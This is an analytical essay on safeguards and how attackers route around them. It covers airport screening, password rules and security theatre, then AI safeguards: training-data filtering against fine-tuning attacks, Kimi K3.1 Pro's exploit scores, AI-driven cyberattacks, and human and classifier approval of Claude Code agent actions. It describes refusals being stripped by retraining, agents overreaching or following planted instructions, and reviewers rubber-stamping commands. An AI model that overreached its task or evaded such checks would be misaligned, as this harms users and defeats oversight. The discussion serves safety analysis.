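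An earlier FAA rule, issued in January 1972, ordered airlines to screen passengers more tightly but let them choose among a behavioural profile, a metal detector, an identity check and a physical search. It didn't reduce hijacking attempts on US flights. Dugan and colleagues suggest that hijackers may not have noticed the change, whereas anyone in an airport could see a metal detector. If they are right, the detectors worked partly because people could see them, and an opponent knowing about a safeguard doesn't always weaken it.

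### What terrorists did instead

A drop in hijackings is less of a gain if would-be hijackers attack in other ways. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler looked for this substitution in quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. The counts came from ITERATE, a dataset of each incident's date, place, type and casualties compiled from news reports, according to Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an article from Enders's university.

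The method in Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, combines vector autoregression with intervention analysis. Vector autoregression predicts how many attacks of each kind there will be in a quarter from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters. Intervention analysis adds a variable that is 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards. In simplified form:

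yₜ = a + A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + … + cDₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the list of counts for quarter t, a is a list of constants, and the A terms describe how each kind of attack tends to follow the others. Dₜ is the policy variable, c gives the change in each kind of attack when the policy starts, and eₜ is the unexplained variation. Because the model covers all kinds of attack together, it can show a fall in one alongside a rise in another.

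Sandler (2003) estimates in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that after the detectors arrived there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings that didn't involve planes and 7 more assassinations. The two increases come to about 19 attacks per quarter, more than the fall in hijackings. Threats also fell, so these three figures don't give the full net change. Bocchino describes the result as one-for-one substitution, in which the detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents.

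Enders and Sandler found the same pattern at US embassies. After the government fortified them in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, according to Sandler. But assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the protected buildings increased. Sandler considers these new attacks more harmful to society than the ones the fortifications prevented.

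The 1973 figures may not show hijackers switching to other crimes, because most of the hijackers whom the detectors stopped were probably not terrorists. Someone who wanted to go to Cuba, for example, had little reason to assassinate a diplomat instead. Sandler gives an average of more than 16 hijackings per quarter before the detectors, or over 320 between 1968 and 1972. Dugan and colleagues identified only 123 terrorist hijackings from 1947 to 1985. The two datasets use different definitions, so the comparison is rough.

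Some of the extra hostage-takings and assassinations must then have had other causes. The policy variable switches on in 1973 and stays on, so its estimated effect also includes the effects of any other lasting change that began around then. Terrorists may have become more active for political reasons unrelated to airports. This doesn't rule out substitution, but it makes the one-for-one figure hard to accept as a measure of it.

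Later work hasn't settled the size of the effect. A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security and found about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices. The change in total attacks was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely analysed the same events and don't independently confirm one another.

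A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that the total number of attacks stayed the same. Sandler's paper gives US State Department figures of 264 transnational attacks in 1971, 558 in 1972 and 345 in 1973. With swings that large, a study could easily miss a net change of 20 attacks a year in either direction.

Criminologists have found less substitution than the economists did. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) used a different dataset, the Global Terrorism Database, and looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. This avoids much of the problem with hijackers who were not terrorists. They found that some kinds of attack increased, as substitution would predict, while others decreased even though the detectors did nothing to block them, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.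 In an earlier dissertation, *Unstoppable?*, Hsu (2011) studied three counterterrorism measures and found that they worked, in most cases without pushing the attacks elsewhere.

The detectors therefore blocked a real route and very probably did more good than harm, mainly by stopping people who had no other attack in mind. It is far less clear how much they reduced terrorism. This contrast fits the rule that closing one route helps less against an opponent who can choose another route than against independent accidents.

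### Getting past the detector

Terrorists also looked for ways to keep hijacking planes. Sandler reports that they replaced metal guns with plastic ones, and hand grenades with bottles of inflammable liquid, neither of which sets off a metal detector. Once news reports had described a trick, any other group could copy it. He thinks the authorities failed to anticipate these changes and were slow to respond to them.

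An attacker can also target the checkpoint or the people around it. Istanbul's Ataturk Airport screened everyone at the terminal entrance, which most US airports don't do. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) reports that screeners there turned attackers away in 2016, and the attackers came back armed. Screening can protect the planes, but people waiting at the entrance are still exposed.

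The response to hijackings also depended on the assumption that hijackers wanted to land somewhere. US policy was not to resist hijackers who forced a plane to fly to Cuba, because officials thought this was the least likely to get anyone hurt. That was sensible when a passenger with a gun wanted to go to Havana, but it would have been a terrible policy for dealing with a hijacker who wanted to crash the plane.

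There was evidence against the assumption well before 2001. Hijackers who seized a Pan Am plane in Karachi in September 1986 had planned to crash it into an Israeli city, as their trial revealed two years later. In December 1994 hijackers seized an Air France flight from Algiers, intending to crash it into Paris, but French commandos stormed it in Marseille. Sandler finds it "rather incomprehensible" that the authorities had dismissed the possibility of a deliberate crash. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed just under 3,000 people, yet under the FAA's definition of success Dugan and colleagues would have had to count the hijackings as failures. A database built on that definition could show hijackers becoming less successful without capturing the most important threat, the use of planes as weapons.

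Governments tightened airport security again after the 9/11 attacks. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) didn't find the increase in attacks on Americans abroad that would be expected if terrorists had simply moved to easier targets. But *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020) found that the share of those attacks that killed somebody rose from 23% to about 64%, a change that a count of attacks alone would have missed. The rise was much smaller without Iraq and Afghanistan, so the wars there explain a good part of it.

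### Password rules and the route they block

Many websites require passwords to mix capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols. These composition rules are meant to prevent guessing, and in theory they should help a lot. A random password of eight lowercase letters has 26⁸ possibilities, or about 2 × 10¹¹. If the eight characters are instead drawn from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a standard US keyboard, there are about 6 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, roughly 29,000 times as many.

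But people rarely choose passwords at random. Someone who would have chosen "monkey" can satisfy the rules with "Monkey1!", and an attacker can guess that many people will do the same. If the attacker starts with 10,000 common words, capitalising the first letter and adding one of ten digits and one of ten common symbols gives a million passwords to try. The rules have made the list 100 times longer, rather than 29,000 times. An attacker who had stolen the site's hashed passwords could test a million guesses in under a second if the site used a fast hash function.

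Some organisations also make people change their passwords every 90 days. The rule could help if a thief quietly keeps using a stolen password, although a thief who steals it at a random point in the cycle would still have 45 days on average. It doesn't help if the thief uses the password at once. People who frequently have to change their passwords tend to choose weak, predictable ones, so the next one after "Summer2025!" may well be "Autumn2025!". Anyone who knows the old password has a good first guess at the new one.

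Attackers often don't need to guess passwords. In phishing, the user types the password into a fake login page, and the symbols in it don't help. People also reuse passwords, so a thief who gets one from a badly protected site can try it on other sites. If a site stores its passwords unhashed, a thief who copies its database can read the strong ones as easily as the weak ones. The rules block none of these routes. They may encourage reuse, since a person who has memorised a password that every site accepts has a reason to keep using it.

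The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has reversed its advice on passwords. In 2003 it drafted guidance that encouraged mixed characters and regular changes. By 2017 it was advising that sites "should not" impose composition rules or make people change passwords periodically. By August 2024 the draft of the next version had changed this to "shall not", which in NIST documents marks a requirement rather than a recommendation. The blogger jpluimers (2025), in *If your organisation still requires users to change passwords periodically*, thought that organisations that kept such rules deserved public shaming.

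The final version of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) kept the ban. A site must still force a change if there is evidence that somebody has stolen the password. Unlike a 90-day timer, this ties the change to an actual theft. The guidelines also recommend that sites accept spaces and set any length limit at 64 characters or higher, so that people can use long phrases. Sites may accept passwords as short as eight characters only if logging in also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

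These changes deal with guessing more directly than the old rules did. A long phrase can be hard to guess and still easy to remember, and a second proof of identity can stop a thief who has only the password. But a site that changed only its length rule would be just as vulnerable to phishing, because a fake login page captures a long password as easily as a short one.

### When reassurance is worth having

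A measure that does little to stop an attack may still have some use. Schneier (2007) usually criticises such measures, but partly defends them in *In Praise of Security Theater*. His example is a hospital where every newborn wore an electronic tag that would set off an alarm if anyone carried the baby out of the ward. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, out of roughly four million births a year, so the chance of abduction was about 1 in 375,000, far lower than the infant mortality rate of 1 in 145.

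Schneier thinks the tags exist mainly to reassure mothers, and he doesn't object. Doctors often have to take a baby away for tests, and a cheap bracelet makes that easier to bear. He says much the same about the seals on medicine bottles, which became common in the 1980s after widely reported poisonings. A poisoner could get through a seal with a syringe, but few people were trying to poison medicines, and the seals reduced the public's fear to a level closer to the real danger. He even thinks posting troops with unloaded guns in US airports after September 2001 was probably the right decision, because it helped nervous people fly again.

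Schneier's argument depends on people being more afraid than they should be. Fear can lead to bad decisions. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, gives the example of people who avoid flying when the alternatives are more dangerous. Cheap reassurance gives people a more accurate view of the danger if the risk really is as low as it makes them feel. Schneier adds that most security theatre is still a bad bargain because it costs more than it is worth or makes people feel safer than they are.

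The defence also fails if the danger grows. Glaskowsky reports that an audience member at one of Schneier's talks argued that people who feel safe because of a show of security will keep feeling safe when the threat gets worse. The seals are reasonable while poisoning is rare, but if it became common, they would encourage people to trust bottles they ought to check.

Glaskowsky himself puts pre-2001 airport checkpoints in this category. He writes that they inconvenienced travellers more than hijackers, and that hijackings were rare before and after them. But hijackings were not rare in 1969, and the 1973 measures cut attempts on US flights by about 80%. The checkpoints may have reassured passengers, but they also stopped hijackings.

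Schneier's defence doesn't fit password rules well, because most people aren't excessively afraid of having their passwords stolen. When a website accepts "Monkey1!" and labels it strong, the user may feel safe enough to reuse it for a bank account.

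## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data

Hashing protects passwords because the computer never stores the passwords themselves. Training-data filtering applies the same idea to AI models. The developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns about the subject and cannot reveal it.

The safeguard is designed for a particular route to failure, in which someone wants to cause harm but lacks the skill. They download an open-weight model, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, ask it for help and use the answer. Filtering the training data is meant to make that answer useless.

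Refusals are a weak barrier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the model's weights, consistently undo existing methods for making open models resist tampering. This is probably because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge. The paper quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen requests and cut off users, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can't do either or get the weights back.

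If a model's training data never included the dangerous knowledge, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable text and some ability to judge that text. That should be harder than removing a refusal. But this argument works only if the dangerous ability comes from text a filter can recognise, the model can't work out the missing material from what is left, and the attacker can't easily supply it. These assumptions look doubtful for hacking and more plausible for biology.

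### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing sixth

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it released, but kept the general coding tasks.

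Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models on this test.

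| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the further training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, from 33.3% to 90.5%. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, leaving the released model with a gain of 47.7 points.

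With the cuts, the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, a much larger relative change than the fall in successes. That could matter to an attacker with only one possible target, but many attackers will take any target that works. If each task were a separate target, an attacker would need an average of 1.10 targets per success using the model without the cuts (1 ÷ 0.905) and 1.23 using the released one (1 ÷ 0.81), only 12% more.

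Attackers can also switch to another model. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have had the highest score of the open models in the table, at 90.5%. DeepSeek's model now has the highest, at 85.7%, so the cuts lower the best score available to attackers by 4.8 points, about half the drop in K3.1 Pro's own score.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, which is narrower than making the model harmless. The cuts met that aim, since the released model scored below one that people could already download. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is a reasonable case for releasing the model, but 81% is still a high score.

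General coding skill probably explains much of what survived. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, write and run a program, and find out why the program failed. Fixing bugs takes the same skills, and Moonshot was training the model to be good at them. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot's hacking test also supplies the code and a hint, so a model can do well without having memorized much about the flaw.

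K3.1 Pro could also have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, since Moonshot made the cuts in the later stages of training. The filter may also have missed some of the material. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations from general coding skill. A developer could find out more by filtering from the start of training and checking whether the hacking score still rose along with the ordinary coding score.

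Government tests support the view that a weak model was followed by a strong one. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in July that included writing working attacks for known flaws. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Five months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model to which Anthropic restricts access.

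*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close, and neither got through the hardest network. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

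K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the institute's hacking tasks, so an attacker with similar requests could skip the second step of the assumed route, stripping out refusals. Each successful attack cost about $42. If the cuts reduced success on these networks in the same proportion as in Moonshot's own test, which is only a guess, they added less than $5 to that price.

### Filtering biology text from the start

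O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the AISI and the University of Oxford, filtered the training data from the beginning. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but differed in how much biology the researchers had removed from it.

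Their filter had two steps. The first let through any document with fewer than two words from a list of technical terms, which was over 90% of documents. A small classifier could then judge the rest by their content. The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had caught, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The milder version used the classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents, and removed only about 5% there. The two-step filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

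To test what the models knew, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to the dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model that knew nothing could seem to know quite a lot. To correct for this, the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

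O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities after the filtering, based on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading. They concede that removing so many documents could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

The researchers then tried to undo the safeguard by training the models further on biology text. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. One of those is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on unrelated text, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from such retraining. Resistance to retraining protects against accidents as well as attacks, because companies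 often retrain open models on their own documents and could destroy a safeguard unintentionally.

Retraining for ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect the shortage of good text to be the bigger obstacle. Making the question set and its accompanying biology texts cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But they say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such material relates to the results, which leaves the safeguard's strength against a determined attacker uncertain.

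Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on 1,000 biology questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so each method covered a weakness of the other. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. This reply is fair when the text is easy to follow, but weaker when the reader needs a model to explain it, as the unskilled person in the assumed route does.

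The researchers also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods by adding documents full of wrong biology to the training data. This didn't work much better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

All the models were small and lightly trained, and had no training as chatbots. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large. A model that size might work out missing facts from the rest of biology, and experiments on small models can't rule that out. As with the defences against prompt injection, a more skilful attacker might do better than the researchers did. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have said they filter their training data, but that none has given precise details of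 what it removed or how it tested the result.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hacking offers something that the biology experiment can't, a record of real attacks to compare with the assumed route. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (The resellers sell access to models that run on a developer's servers.)

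The hacking software was mostly designed for companies to test their own defences. It lets an AI agent search a network quickly and exhaustively, learn from each failure and keep going at little cost. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new. An attacker might take only minutes to find a key (a code that gives access to a system) that had been forgotten for years. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

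| | Assumed route | What the NCSC saw |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the method | The model's own knowledge | Hacking software, with a model to run it |
| Access to a model | Downloaded weights | Downloaded weights or resold access |
| What the attacker gains | A skill they lack | Speed, persistence and low cost |
| Weakness in the target | Any flaw the model can exploit | Familiar ones that the owner had left open |

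Some of the attackers did use open models, which was the first step of the assumed route, but a filter would have removed little that they needed. The software already contained the methods, and the model mainly had to read the results, choose what to try next and keep going, which are general skills that Moonshot kept in the model. An attacker who finds a forgotten key doesn't need to write an exploit. Attackers who bought resold access weren't using downloaded weights, so filtering an open model wouldn't have affected them. The rise also began in September, before Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro, so attackers were already managing with other models.

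Filtering could matter more for attacks that need a new exploit. When a software company discloses a flaw, attackers race to use it before customers install the fix. In Moonshot's test, which resembles that race, cuts to the training data made the model fail twice as often. A stronger filter might give organisations that are slow to install fixes more time, provided that attackers couldn't switch to another model.

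The NCSC's evidence also has gaps. It can't include attacks that a filter prevented. The agency says current hacking software is easy to detect, but a quiet intruder with a new exploit would be less likely to appear in any report, so the real mix of attacks may include more skilled ones than the NCSC has seen. Still, the agency says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has observed. Against those attacks, an organisation would gain far more from finding its forgotten keys than from any change to a model's training data, which fits a wider argument for putting defences outside the model.

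### Why biology could be different

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. Studies by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues removed toxic or other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive, and may need some examples of abuse to learn what to avoid. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents should leave a gap in the model's knowledge. This hypothesis would explain why filtering worked in their experiment but not in the other two studies.

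On this view, hacking depends partly on facts about particular programs, but much of it is a general skill that developers want their models to have. A model can also test an attack on software in seconds, so it can make up for missing knowledge by trial and error. In biology, a model can't check most ideas without somebody doing laboratory work, which is slow and needs skill, so a missing fact should be harder to replace.

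The difference may shrink as models improve. Developers want models that are good at biology, and a model that reasons well about it might work out some of the missing information. Software agents that search scientific papers could retrieve the missing text without retraining. Also, the questions in *Deep Ignorance* measured factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues say these questions don't directly test whether a model could help somebody cause harm. A filter could lower the score without changing what a user could do.

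Filtering biology text is probably still worth doing for an open-weight model. It takes few resources, and in these experiments it did little measurable harm to the models' performance. The developer has to decide before training, because nobody can filter a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

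## Requiring a person to approve what an AI does

Under human approval, the AI proposes an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas filtering the training data limits what the model knows.

Human approval is attractive because it can stop a dangerous action whatever makes it dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why the coding agent might do harm. It might go further than the user wanted, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, or pursue a goal of its own (which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice). Refusing the action stops the harm in all four cases. Approval therefore does well on the first of the six questions, because it comes at the last step before the harm, and most routes have to pass through that step.

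Human approval depends on the approver having time to look, information that would reveal a mistake, the skill to recognise it, the authority to refuse and a reason to use that authority. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an AI agent to "cancel my job" on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command would have looked normal, and an approver could have caught the mistake only by checking whose job it was.

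### Human oversight in law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. *Article 14* requires whoever supplies such a system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. These requirements cover information, skill and authority, but the article doesn't specify how long a reviewer should have or give the reviewer any reason to say no.

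The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. This is the only cognitive bias the act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough. The bias also depends on how a system is designed and where people use it, and they argue that the act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address those causes.

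One experiment suggests it is right to doubt that a human reviewer will reliably catch an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the effect of bad advice but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

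The legal scholar Ben Green raised a broader objection before the act passed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the job they assign. He thought the policies could do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm. Before an agency used an algorithm, Green wanted it to produce evidence that its oversight would work. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly criticizes people who treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is involved.

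### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

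To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that decides whether an action should go ahead. The four combinations of outcomes follow from the totals that Anthropic reports:

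| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused only 6, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

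The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users refuse 3% of all requests, most of which are presumably harmless. The groups are different people, but if the comparison is roughly fair, a tired reviewer is hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one, so approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

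The testers had less reason to say no than most developers do, because they worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Someone in charge of a live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping.

Its data from real use point the same way, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

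In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval each time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

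That advice is sensible, because the classifier makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overreached, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic admits that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every command carefully, although its tester study suggests that few people do.

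### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Most of what follows comes from unnamed officials.

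The school was once part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by about 2017 it had a separate entrance and was walled off from the rest of the compound, but US databases still listed the site as military. When the war began, staff entered it with other candidates into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes, which recommended it as a target for the first day. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed bad intelligence, outdated images and too much trust in Maven. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, although it isn't clear why.

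Palantir told Bloomberg that its software had not been shown to be at fault. The company said it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources who said that human analysts had missed the changes in the images or had failed to record what was publicly known about the school. He argues that an AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it.

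These accounts can be reconciled. People created the false record and failed to correct it. Others may then have trusted Maven to find errors it was never designed to find. If so, the software could have worked as intended and still made the mistake harder to catch.

A person probably made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed so, and EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. Whether that person could have saved the school depends on what they could see.

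| Evidence that the site was a school | Where it was | Could the final approver have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| New walls, a separate entrance and playground markings | Satellite images from 2016 onwards | Only by getting newer images and comparing them with the old ones |
| An analyst's note from 2019 about changes at the site | A system not connected to the target database | Not from the target record |
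| The school's website and its entry on Google Maps | The public internet | Yes, by searching |
| Warnings that the intelligence was out of date | The Pentagon's target-development platform | Yes, if the reports are right |

The first three rows describe a common-cause failure. The recommendation and the approval relied on the same old record, so a reviewer who compared them would have found that they agreed. More reviewers would not have helped much. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. Checking the underlying intelligence was a separate, optional step, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it.

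The last row shows a different kind of failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN report that the platform repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence. CNN's follow-up, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets. If so, they had a reason to doubt the record and the authority to wait. This also weakens Albergotti's claim, made four months earlier, that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

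The pace of the attack made a careful check less likely. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Torpey reports that no such specialist reviewed the site before the launch. A false record could have led to the same strike even if someone had typed the target list by hand. But a slower process would have left more time to check each target, so AI's speed could have contributed to the strike even if every recommendation followed correctly from the data.

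### Waiting for a yes or relying on a no

In Yudkowsky's MIRI dialogue, Coral separates two ways of keeping a person in charge when an AI system discovers a powerful new ability. The system can use the ability while an operator watches, ready to press a suspend button, or it can wait until the operator has approved that use. The button protects people only if the operator is present, notices the problem and reacts before the harm is done. An operator can easily be too late, as OpenAI was in responding to early signs of one of the agent incidents of 2026. A system that has to wait for approval won't use the ability while the operator is asleep. Like hashing the passwords, requiring approval removes an assumption from the design, in this case that the operator will react in time.

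Article 14 contains both designs. With the stop button, the system continues unless a person intervenes. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do a lot of damage.

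Making an AI wait for approval stops it from acting when the approver is absent, but not when the approver says yes without paying attention. Claude Code waited for approval, and people approved 97% of its requests. Waiting also delays the work, which gives people a reason to approve quickly or turn the requests off.

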